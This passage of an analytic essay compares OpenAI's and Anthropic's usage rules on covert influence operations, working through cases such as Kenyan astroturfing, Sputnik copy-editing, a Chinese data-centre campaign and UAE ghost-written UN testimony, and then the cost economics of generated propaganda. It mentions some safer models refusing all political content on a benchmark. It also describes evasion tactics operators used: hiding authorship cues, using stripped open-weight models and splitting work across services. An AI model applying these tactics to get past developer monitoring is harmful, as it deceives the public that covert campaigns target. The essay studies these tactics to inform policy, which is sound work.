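| Anthropic: deceptive campaigns | No | In most clauses | In the clause on networks of outlets | In the sponsorship clause | In most clauses | Yes |
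| Anthropic: democratic processes | In some clauses | In some clauses | In the clause on automated messages | Yes | In some clauses | Yes |

Suppose an operation publishes thousands of accurate posts supporting a candidate under the names of invented voters. OpenAI can ban the user for scaled campaigning without checking whether the voters exist, while Anthropic has to establish that they don't or that the user is hiding something else. OpenAI's definition of campaigning does not cover posts that attack a foreign government's war policy without naming a candidate, party or ballot measure, so in that case OpenAI also has to look for deceit.

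### Two definitions of an influence operation

The companies also define influence operations in their threat reports. These definitions affect which cases they report as influence operations, but a use can violate their usage policies without meeting either definition.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) defines influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who do not reveal their true identity or intentions. In September, Anthropic defined them as efforts to manipulate the information environment with "the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what individuals or groups perceive, believe or do. Anthropic adds that operators "typically" conceal the activity's origin, sponsorship or coordination.

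The word "typically" makes Anthropic's definition wider, because it means that concealment is not required. If a state broadcaster airs, under its own name, a story that its editors know to be false, their intent to deceive is enough to meet Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's definition seems to exclude the broadcast because everyone can see who made it. One could count the editors' hidden intentions as concealment, but the definition would then cover almost all propaganda, since almost every propagandist hides some intention. Anthropic's nine cases include work for openly state-owned Russian media, though some of the people involved also disguised where material came from.

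Anthropic's definition also covers attempts to manipulate a few individuals. One actor in its report cloned a real activist's account to talk to his contacts inside Iran. Private conversations like these don't obviously manipulate public opinion, so they would fall under OpenAI's definition only if they were meant to affect a political outcome.

Cases that only OpenAI's definition includes are harder to find. A possible example is an organiser who adds invented names to a petition that forces a referendum once it has enough signatures. The organiser is covertly and deceptively trying to influence a political outcome, but may not be manipulating the information environment if nobody reads the names. Anthropic could reply that the organiser has covertly influenced the beliefs of the official who counts them.

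Goldstein and colleagues' earlier definition, "covert or deceptive efforts", is closer to Anthropic's because it requires only one of the two features. Since the two companies' definitions differ, the numbers of operations they report are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's definitions also differ somewhat. For its 2026 election tests, Anthropic described influence operations as "coordinated efforts" to sway public opinion or politics using invented identities, made-up material or tricks that make content look more popular than it is. Because this description requires both coordination and one of these methods, it could leave out a real commentator who publishes accurate articles for an undisclosed sponsor, whom the definition in the threat report would include.

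### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's early rule was a single line in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), under which users could not "engage in coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". The policy defined neither term. The rule was part of a list that covered any use "in connection with" the prohibited conduct, so a user who only wrote a network's posts could not easily argue that the rule didn't apply because someone else ran the accounts. A separate rule barred businesses from using Claude for political campaigning or lobbying.

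In June 2024 Anthropic extended its political restrictions to everyone. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, this stopped a resident from getting help with a letter to the council in favour of a cycle lane, both because the letter supports a position and because it lobbies an official. Anthropic also replaced the line about coordinated inauthentic behaviour with rules against misleading information and against fake personas that mislead others about the origin of content. The policy no longer used the term, but such behaviour would still have broken several of its rules.

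Anthropic dropped its broad political ban the following year. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the company had thought the ban appropriate while the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown, but users had said it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic would prohibit only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting. It called the risks "still prominent" but judged that a narrower rule could address them while hindering honest users less. The present rules on democratic processes no longer have a clause on voter targeting, so a campaign that openly tailors messages to voters has more freedom with Claude than with ChatGPT, if it follows Anthropic's privacy rules.

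The 2025 update also introduced separate guidance for agents, which can carry out an influence operation as well as write content for it. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using them to "automate influence operations or coordinated inauthentic behavior". It also forbids artificial likes and comments, manipulation of online polls, mass reporting of other people's posts, and the use of multiple accounts to get round a platform's safeguards. Anthropic presents these as examples of how its general policy applies. That policy makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply, including when an agent acts through a browser or another connected system. Operators are therefore responsible even when the agent itself chose the prohibited action.

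### How OpenAI's rules changed

At first, OpenAI controlled what developers could build. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it clarified in February 2021 that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. Developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations.

Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion and that, "until we know more", people could not build applications for political campaigning and lobbying. In October 2025 it adopted one set of rules for all its products. A copy of its *Usage policies* from that November has the current wording, which forbids political campaigning in general, whether or not anyone builds an application.

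The wording of OpenAI's ban became broader between 2024 and 2025, but the help page narrows the ban to scaled campaign messages and lists the work that campaigns may do. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated this distinction between banned and permitted work in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements on its own platform.

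OpenAI's justification has also changed. In 2024 the reason was that it did not know how persuasive its models were. It now says that it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, and that norms for political use are still developing. The rule could therefore remain sensible even if experiments showed that personalised messages from language models had little effect.

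OpenAI began to rely more on usage policies in April 2025, when it downgraded persuasion as a risk in its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, considered this a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service, and added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release. This difficulty is a good reason to have usage rules, but they are much less protective if the developer cannot detect violations.

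OpenAI's usage policies set rules for users, who can lose access for breaking them. The company also publishes a *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to respond to requests. The October 2025 version included a commitment not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for eroding participation in civic processes.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, two of which bear on deception and manipulation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The value of human agency requires it to help people understand their situation and make their own decisions.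 In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Honesty in this sense mainly concerns the model's own statements. If a user asks for a post in the voice of an invented nurse, the model does not deceive the user, who knows that the nurse is invented. The risk is to people who later read the post and are not part of the conversation. Human agency and minimising harm, another of the five values, seem more relevant to them. But the model can act on those values only if it can tell that the user wants the nurse for a covert campaign rather than a short story.

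### What a developer has to find out

These rules differ partly because they require the developer to know different things. To enforce a ban on false content, the developer has to decide what is true, which is easy for a wrong polling date but hard for an accusation of corruption that no court has yet examined. Such a ban also misses accurate content with a false source, such as the genuine academic articles that the website in OpenAI's August report had copied, sometimes under the wrong author's name.

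A ban on deceptive behaviour doesn't require the developer to judge whether content is true, but it does require evidence about the user. An honest resident and the operator of forty fake residents could send a model the same request for a comment about crime figures, so the developer has to look for other signs, such as dozens of matching biographies or an instruction to remove any trace of the writer's nationality. Russian operators that OpenAI identified gave such instructions. Without these signs, the developer cannot know how the user will use the comment. Some innocent users will also look suspicious. A novelist may need many characters from one town, and a translator may legitimately ask for text that sounds native.

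OpenAI can enforce its ban on scaled campaigning without knowing whether a text is true or who will sign it. It only needs to see that the text supports a candidate and count how many versions the user has requested. The drawback is that the ban also restricts honest campaigns.

Suppose 1,000 users mass-produce campaign messages, and ten of them are covert operators. A fully enforced ban on scaled campaigning stops all ten but also blocks the 990 honest users. Suppose a ban on deception stops six of the operators and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest users, about ten people. The ban on scaled campaigning then stops four more operators and blocks about 980 more honest users. It is the better rule only if missing one operator is at least as bad as wrongly blocking 245 honest users (980/4).

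Whether it is worth blocking 245 campaigners to stop one operation depends on how much harm a typical operation does. It is hard to justify if most operations reach almost nobody, but might be justified if a few could swing an election. Developers may therefore choose different rules on campaigning because they estimate the danger differently or value honest political speech differently, even if they agree completely about fake voters.

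### Government customers

Governments, including democratic ones, also run influence operations. For example, Facebook removed a network that people associated with the French military had used in Africa. It therefore matters whether a government can negotiate an exemption from a developer's usage policy.

Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The 2024 policy contained the same wording. In its published explanation of the exceptions, Anthropic gave the example of allowing selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. It said all other restrictions, including the ban on disinformation campaigns, would still apply.

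Anthropic has publicly excluded disinformation campaigns only from the arrangement it describes as an example. Its usage policy has no list of prohibitions that every government contract must keep, which leaves open what other contracts might permit. The exclusion also may not cover every influence operation, since an agency that used invented citizens to spread accurate information might argue that it was not running a disinformation campaign.

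OpenAI must review and approve any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use, and may grant particular partners exceptions to its usual rules. Its principles for national security partnerships list what it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. The list does not include disinformation or influence operations, and the principles "do not categorically exclude" intelligence or offensive military operations.

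OpenAI's general ban on deceit still applies to governments that run fake accounts, unless OpenAI grants an exception. Nothing in the principles specifically prevents it from granting one for a covert campaign aimed at people in another country. OpenAI would find it harder to approve a campaign aimed at a government's own voters, because it refuses to support the use of AI to circumvent elections or the lines of responsibility that keep officials accountable.

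In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, AI Spectrum India reported. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms and then reached an agreement that allows OpenAI's models in classified operations, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not verify its claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism by announcing stricter terms, which the company said would stop domestic spying.

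Neither of Anthropic's two refusals concerned influence operations. The refusals were the points on which the company and the Pentagon could not agree, so a prohibition on influence operations that the Pentagon never challenged would not have come up. The dispute therefore does not show whether the contracts kept that prohibition, although some commenters inferred that Anthropic must have been willing to allow disinformation campaigns. The public record does not settle whether the US military may use either company's models for covert persuasion abroad.

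### Models that users have downloaded

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on their control over access to enforce their rules. Anthropic, for example, can warn users, slow or limit their use, or close their accounts. Open-weight models instead come with a licence, which is a legal permission to use the files, sometimes with conditions.

Model licences differ in whether they prohibit deceptive uses. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 under a licence that requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which prohibits disinformation and fake online engagement. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the files as long as they keep the copyright and permission notice. The MIT licence has no rules about propaganda, so someone who runs R1 on their own computers to write posts for a thousand fake accounts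 does not breach it, although they may well break the law or a platform's rules.

Where a licence has conditions, they can influence companies with something to lose. A cloud provider that hosts the model may stop serving a customer who breaks the conditions, and a registered marketing firm may worry about a lawsuit or losing its right to use the model. The developer can also refuse further business with a known offender.

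However, ending the licence does not delete the user's copy of the model, and the developer has no account to close. To sue, the developer must discover that someone used its model, identify the user, and find a court whose judgment the user can't ignore. Influence operations are organised to avoid being identified, and a state agency is unlikely to fear a claim for breach of licence. The operators in Iran and China whom Frenkel and colleagues described are difficult both to identify and to hold to a judgment.

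Developers of closed models also try to prevent copying. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, partly because training can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. It also requires approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale and training. These rules are meant to let developers supervise how their models' capabilities are used, but they do not stop an operator from using a freely available model that already writes well enough.

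## Borderline cases under the policies

The policies are easy to apply when invented voters spread a forged document. They are harder to apply when the content is true, the publisher is well known, the speakers are real or the campaign sells groceries. Anthropic reported three such cases in 2026 and OpenAI reported one. Anthropic closed the accounts in its cases before its present policy took effect in November, so it must have applied the previous version, which also prohibited deceptive political uses. The present wording shows how it would probably decide them now.

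### Political and commercial astroturfing

In Kenya, a single user had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly fifty and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments rather than a campaign. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The user chose the talking points and hashtags beforehand and often supplied drafts for Claude to make sound more human. The user also applied this template to retail brands under the name Elkins Marketer, and once had Claude turn a promotional broadcast into casual-looking tweets with a link in every fifth post.

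Anthropic removed the account and described the operation as domestic coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It found no evidence of government involvement, though it thought the user was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. It did not say whether the retail work alone would have led to a ban.

Anthropic's present policy lists "astroturfing" and "fake reviews" in the same clause, which forbids misleading people about how widely a view on any subject is held. Inventing fifty shoppers who praise a brand of flour breaks that rule, as inventing fifty voters would. OpenAI's bans on deceit and spam also apply to both cases. Deceptive marketing therefore breaks the same rules as deceptive political campaigning, even though a campaign about flour would not meet OpenAI's definition of an influence operation.

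There is still a good reason to punish political campaigns more severely than commercial ones. A shopper misled by the flour campaign loses the price of a bag and can buy another brand the next week, but a voter misled by the political campaign has to wait years to vote again, and the result also binds people who never saw the tweets. A developer could reasonably warn the marketer and ban the political operator, although in Kenya the same account did both jobs.

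The best argument the user could make against the ban is that any duty to disclose the payment fell on the influencers who posted the tweets. Anthropic found influencers as well as fake accounts in this network, and it observes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to manipulate narratives. Influencers are real people, and advertising agencies often write text for others to post. But the user had asked Claude for text that would hide the existence of a campaign, so concealment was part of the request.

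### Openly state-owned media

Anthropic removed four accounts whose users had Claude rewrite and polish copy before publication, as a newsroom sub-editor would. The Russian state openly owns or funds Sputnik and RT, so it is less obvious what their staff could have been hiding.

One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and a network of other outlets then repeated them. The user also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for broadcast, using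 material from newswires and from Russia's foreign intelligence service and Defence Ministry.

The contractor concealed the source from readers of the Telegram channel, who could not tell that a Sputnik producer was overseeing what they read. The former editor concealed the lack of independent confirmation. Several outlets copying one report provide only one piece of evidence, but readers may count several if the outlets seem to have reported the story separately. Anthropic's current clause on outlets that only appear independent covers both practices. Its ban on misleading information about a person would cover the claims about Sandu even if Sputnik had published them all under its own name.

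The employee who wrote captions is the difficult case. Viewers can easily find out who owns RT, and a caption under its logo is openly RT's. In one case tied to Russian state media, a user told Claude to drop its warnings that claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed. If the caption writer did this, viewers were misled about how reliable the claims were, but not about who was making them.

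Arguably, banning this employee amounts to banning an employer. Democracies also fund broadcasters for foreign audiences, such as the BBC World Service, whose sub-editors shorten wire copy and quote defence ministries. If the same work is an offence at RT, the reason must be either who owns the outlet or whether its output is true. Anthropic could reasonably say that RT's output is often false, but it would then need to point to false captions. Of the four bans, this one seems to me the weakest on grounds of deception. It may have had another basis, since Anthropic restricts the countries in which people may use Claude, and an employee working from an unsupported country would have broken that rule whatever they wrote.

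### True complaints from false speakers

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of banned accounts, which OpenAI named the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for short English comments in which Americans from various backgrounds complained that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. OpenAI thought the users were probably part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

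The complaint had a true basis. The users asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Capacity prices were rising, and households can end up paying for them, though people can reasonably disagree about how much of the increase is due to data centres. Fake accounts on X posted the comments and images beside links to genuine news stories. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) states in its headline that the campaign "used facts that happen to be true".

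OpenAI accepted that the debate was legitimate and that the public already had these concerns, but objected that the operators were "hiding who they were and what motivated them". The comments did not concern a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the case for the ban rests on deceit. Someone who writes "our bill went up again" implies both that bills are rising and that they pay one. Bills were rising, but the Americans complaining about them were fake, like the forty residents who posted accurate crime figures.

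OpenAI has an interest in the debate over data centres because it needs them. In its report, it calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and describes related accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI was therefore investigating a campaign against its industry and, in part, against itself. It might not have looked as hard for accounts that posed as Americans and praised data centres, and outsiders cannot check.

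The report could also make it easier to dismiss real opponents of data centres as dupes of Beijing. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, argues that people are exaggerating thin evidence of Chinese influence in policy discussions. He cites polls by the news site Heatmap, in which registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby but opposed it by 71% to 21% the following May. He attributes the backlash mainly to American media coverage, social media and ordinary disputes over land use.

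These are good reasons to be careful with the finding, but they do not show that the ban was wrong. Accounts posing as Americans would break the rule whichever side they took. The users had also hidden their location with VPNs to reach ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. OpenAI said it had found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. Outsiders can examine the posts on X, but they have to trust OpenAI about the ChatGPT accounts that connect those posts to China.

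Anthropic had the opposite incentive in its case involving the United Arab Emirates. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, as a part-owner of the company. Anthropic nevertheless published a report linking an operation to UAE government officials. A disclosure against an investor's interest is some evidence that a company is impartial, though a single case does not prove it.

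### Ghost-written testimony

Sudan's army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the paramilitaries, which the UAE denies. The operation mainly targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt, but also tried to influence how the UN saw the war.

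According to Anthropic, one user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The user also compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE. For the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, the user had Claude write complete testimony for two named people, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. Both speeches deliberately left out the UAE. Anthropic banned the accounts. Its report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. The list of trends describes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the account of the case Anthropic says it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

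The fake accounts were enough to justify the ban. The testimony is harder to judge because the speakers were real and ghost-writing is usually respectable. Ministers often read out speeches that other people wrote, and OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT to write them.

A minister's speech differs from a witness's in what the audience knows. Everyone understands whose interests a minister represents, and a minister who reads out a speech takes responsibility for it, so listeners would learn little from hearing that an aide wrote it. Witnesses carry weight because listeners assume they are speaking independently and from their own knowledge. The council would have had good reason to discount the speech if it had known that the text came from someone working for a government accused of supporting one side in the war. A practical test is therefore whether the audience would judge the speech differently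 if it knew who was behind it. Anthropic's current clause on hidden sponsorship has much the same effect.

This test might be too broad. Lawyers and advocacy groups help witnesses prepare statements, and governments brief sympathetic organisations. An audience might be less impressed by many honest speakers if it knew about everyone who had helped them. The two Sudanese speakers may also have believed every word, since people can sincerely oppose the Brotherhood whether or not the UAE does. But it matters where the testimony starts. A lawyer normally begins with what the witness knows and helps to express it. Here the user began with a document setting out the operation's mission, wrote the whole testimony and disguised its origin. An embassy that supplied only three paragraphs and asked the witness to keep quiet about it would be a closer case, but I think it should still count as hidden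 sponsorship.

### Letters for real supporters to sign

Suppose a campaign to keep a hospital open uses a model to write 500 versions of a letter to legislators, and 500 real supporters each read a version, agree with it and sign it. The campaign has not invented any supporters, but the variation between the letters could still mislead. Identical letters would make their common origin obvious, whereas a legislator who receives 500 different ones may think that each person wrote their own, and may take that effort as a sign of how much they care. If the legislator's office assumes that an original letter represents twenty constituents and a form letter represents two, the letters will seem to represent 10,000 people rather than 1,000.

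OpenAI would probably prohibit the letters. It could treat them as campaign messages produced at scale if the hospital's future were on the ballot. If legislators were deciding, the ban on lobbying would probably apply instead, although the help page does not define lobbying. Anthropic seems more likely to allow the letters, as long as the campaign doesn't hide its role. Its rule against mass automated messages that conceal their artificial origin could apply if the campaign's software sent the letters, but it applies less clearly if supporters send their own. Anthropic should refuse letters in which the model invents personal details about the signer, such as a sick child.

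The best argument against letting a campaign use a model to write a different letter for each supporter is that the variation has no honest purpose. A campaign that only wanted to help people express their views could offer one letter and invite them to edit it. This argument is persuasive if the model varies the wording at random, but much less so if it works from each supporter's own reasons, because the letters then differ as they would if supporters had written them unaided. A rule that blocked both uses would be hardest on people who find writing difficult, since articulate supporters could still write their own letters.

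### A fake network in a closed environment

Suppose a researcher creates 200 personas on a private copy of a social network to study how a false consensus spreads. The personas resemble an influence operation in most respects, but they mislead nobody, because a model also runs every other account and nobody outside the project sees the posts.

Anthropic's clause on fake personas applies when the purpose is to mislead people, so the simulation does not seem to break it. The project might break the clause on tools, which forbids building systems "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns", because the researcher's software might run a real campaign if someone connected it to a real platform. The researcher could reply that they designed it for study. But Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns contain no research exception, unlike its rules on computer intrusion and surveillance,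 which contain exceptions for authorised security research. A cautious university might therefore conclude that the project is prohibited.

OpenAI's ban on deceit presumably applies only if there is someone to deceive, but OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which could cover the project if it aimed to find out which requests the model will carry out. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, which probably helps an established institute more than a doctoral student.

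A general exception for research would be easy to abuse. Anthropic banned an account behind an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia that had about a thousand fake accounts. The platform's operators had presented it as a defensive tool against disinformation. A model developer might see similar code from such operators and from an honest researcher, and cannot tell from a prompt whether the code will run in a closed environment.

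But if developers refuse all such work, almost nobody else will be able to study these risks on their models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting, which is close to what the researcher wants to do. Anthropic already lets researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for research on influence operations would let the company check the person and the project instead of relying on what someone writes in a prompt.

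### Requests that look innocent singly

Most of these cases involve requests that many honest people also make, such as asking a model to make a comment sound natural, shorten a news report, draw a cartoon about electricity prices or draft a speech about Sudan. The requests violated the policies partly because of a pattern of use, such as repeated batches of fifty tweets, and partly because of facts outside the conversation, such as who would control the accounts and who was paying.

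Developers often learned those facts because the operators were careless or another company helped. The Data Center Bandwagon users uploaded work reports about building credible accounts and avoiding detection. The UAE operation's mission document named senior officials as its intended readers. Anthropic found the Kenyan user after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform. An operator who explained less and divided the work between several services would be harder to identify.

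Anthropic partly allows for this in its testing. It tests how its models respond to influence operations in simulated conversations of several turns. In a separate test of its election rules, it pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would fail half the test. But Anthropic has to label each request in this second test in advance, and a request for an angry comment about electricity bills could be harmful or legitimate depending on who sends it.

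Looking for patterns helps, but mistakes remain likely because honest users far outnumber operators. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for political posts, and 100 of them run covert operations. Suppose also that 60% of the operators and 1% of the honest users make a suspicious request, such as asking for many comments in different invented voices. A developer that bans everyone who makes this request will ban 60 operators and 999 honest people.

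Suppose the developer bans only users who also tell the model to hide the writer's nationality, which half of those operators do but only one in 200 of those honest users. It will ban 30 operators and about five honest people. Its bans will be far more accurate, but it will miss 70 operators. The figure of five is also right only if the two signs are unrelated among honest users. Political exiles may have good reasons both to write under several names and to hide where they come from. If one in twenty of those honest users showed the second sign, the developer would ban about 50 of them, and most of its bans would be mistakes.

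Even a low error rate can affect many people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, for all types of violation. If 1% of those bans were mistaken, 14,500 accounts were wrongly closed. The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly. A dissident has more reason than most people to use a VPN, and a small campaign without paid writers may need a model more than a large campaign does.

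Blocking does less harm to legitimate users because they can switch to another model, but it is also less useful because covert operators can do the same. OpenAI allows users to appeal its decisions, which will correct some mistakes, but a volunteer who loses access five days before a vote gains little from winning an appeal a week later.

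## What language models add to an operation's output

A ban takes away only the benefit an operator was getting from the model. Most sceptics accept premise 1, that language models raise an operation's output or cut its cost, but how large the gain is and which operators get it are still open questions.

### Uplift as a comparison

Measuring uplift means comparing what operators produce with a model to what they would have produced without it, given the same time and money. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm that people cause with AI, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their work. This is a stricter test than extra output, because an operation can publish twice as much without doing more harm.

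How much a language model adds to an operation's output depends on what the operation would have published without it, and a count of AI-written articles doesn't measure that. Suppose a fake news site publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a month. If its staff would otherwise have copied 900 articles from other sites, the model added 100 articles and some original wording. If they would otherwise have written 50 articles by hand, it added 950.

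Operators can realistically produce many posts without a language model by copying. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "copypasta" campaigns, in which operators write one message by hand and share it repeatedly. Each extra post costs almost nothing, so a model can hardly make it cheaper. But a model can word every post differently, which makes the posts look more like the work of separate people. A count of posts would not show this improvement in quality.

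The result also depends on which period is used for comparison. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, concluded that a Russian-aligned campaign spread false stories faster, in greater volume and at lower cost than Soviet campaigns had. But Soviet propagandists had no websites, so this difference includes the internet's effects on propaganda before language models existed.

### The cost of a post

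Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers on Goldstein and colleagues' comparison between writing posts by hand and checking a model's. Checking here includes the time it takes to prompt the model, and a usable post may still need a light edit. In Musser's notation, the model is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

With almost free generation, this is the same threshold as before, α > 1/p.

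| Variable | Meaning | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Press reports on the Internet Research Agency and a later Russian operation |
| L | Posts that a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 | The same kind of reports |
| α | How many times faster checking is than writing | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers who use AI |
| IC | Cost of generating one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Developers' prices in 2023, with an allowance for self-hosting |
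| p | Share of generated posts that are usable | 0 to 1 | Left open |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. A post written by hand cost 44 cents on average. The model became cheaper once about 25% of its posts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). With 75% usable, an operator could expect to save about $3 million over ten million posts (95% interval: $430,000 to $9.4 million), or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them by hand.

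The labour a model saves depends on how often its posts are usable. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a post by hand takes five minutes, checking a generated one takes one minute, and generating it takes almost no time. The model then saves labour if more than one in five of its posts is usable. A hundred usable posts take 500 minutes by hand. With a model, they take 1,000 minutes if one in ten of its posts is usable, 200 if half are, and about 111 if nine in ten are.

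In this example, raising the share of usable posts from one in five to one in two saves 300 minutes, while raising it further to nine in ten saves only another 89. A mediocre model was therefore already worth having, and later improvements in reliability save less time as long as a person still checks every post.

Musser then added the cost of getting caught. If each detection takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, and the only alternative is writing by hand, the operator gives up on the model only when the developer has about a 4% chance of catching each output. If the operator can switch to an open-weight model that works 90% as well, even the best possible monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts, provided both models produce usable posts more than half the time.

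States have little reason to train their own models for this work. Adapting an existing model would cost $600, while training a new one would cost $4.6 million, based on an estimate for GPT-3. Compared with adapting a model, training one would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. Some governments may publish that many. Musser cites an estimate that China's government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and none would gain from paying for a model.

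The ranges in the table are the weakest part of the analysis. Musser took wages and output from a handful of reports, almost all about Russia. The break-even point depends mainly on α, which is based on data about programmers accepting or rejecting suggested code. A propagandist might check a tweet much faster than a programmer checks a function, or more slowly if a mistake could expose the operation. Not all propagandists try to minimise costs, either. Musser points out that an agency that rewards managers for the size of their departments may not want to replace writers.

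### How reliability and prices have changed

Musser did not set a value for p because it depends on the task. Some earlier evidence on this comes from CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021). Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled in 2020, on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns.

GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It also wrote medium-length stories well from a headline, and did so consistently after further training. It was reasonably good at rewriting news articles with a different slant, though that trial was small. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond. The researchers had a person select the model's best output when the messages were aimed at particular racial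 or religious groups or meant to change people's minds about foreign policy.

GPT-3 tended to wander off the point and adopt extreme views, but the researchers considered these faults less serious in disinformation than elsewhere. They concluded that it could help human operators but not replace them all. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes them as saying that no autonomous system of the time could replace the whole Internet Research Agency. The researchers also considered their results a low-end estimate, because a government would have more resources and fewer scruples.

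These ratings measure how well GPT-3 did each task, not how much uplift it gave. A model may do well at a task that people also find easy. The Next Web (2021) raised this objection, arguing that anyone who wanted misinformation could use a simple program to collect the most popular statements on a radical forum.

Reliability has improved a great deal since then. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* states its main finding in its title. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tested 17 models from eight providers, describes current models as able to write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at little cost. But many of the safer models in that test refused to write any political content. Because a refusal is an unusable output, p can be close to zero for an operator who asks openly, even if the model's ability alone would put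 it close to one.

Operators who run their own models to avoid such refusals may have to use worse models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) found that a Russian network was probably using small versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. Some of the network's articles contained only a message from the model that the source text was unclear and a request for more context. Removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at following instructions.

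Even free text generation would save an operation very little. With Musser's average figures and 75% of posts usable, a checked post costs about 13 cents, of which generation accounts for less than two. In 2023 OpenAI charged 0.006 cents for each token (a word or part of a word) that GPT-4 generated, or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post, and GPT-3.5 was 30 times cheaper. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) has since shown that small models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of a persona, so an operator need not pay a developer at all.

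The other 12 cents or so goes to checking the posts. An operator who stops checking pays only for generation, about one cent a post on Musser's average and less with a cheap model. In 2023 Musser thought few operators would do this, except perhaps those who only wanted to distract people and did not care about the quality of each post. Olejnik's messages could also be evaluated automatically, without human raters. If automatic checks are good enough, they reduce the cost of a post far more than cheaper tokens do.

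### DCWeekly before and after AI

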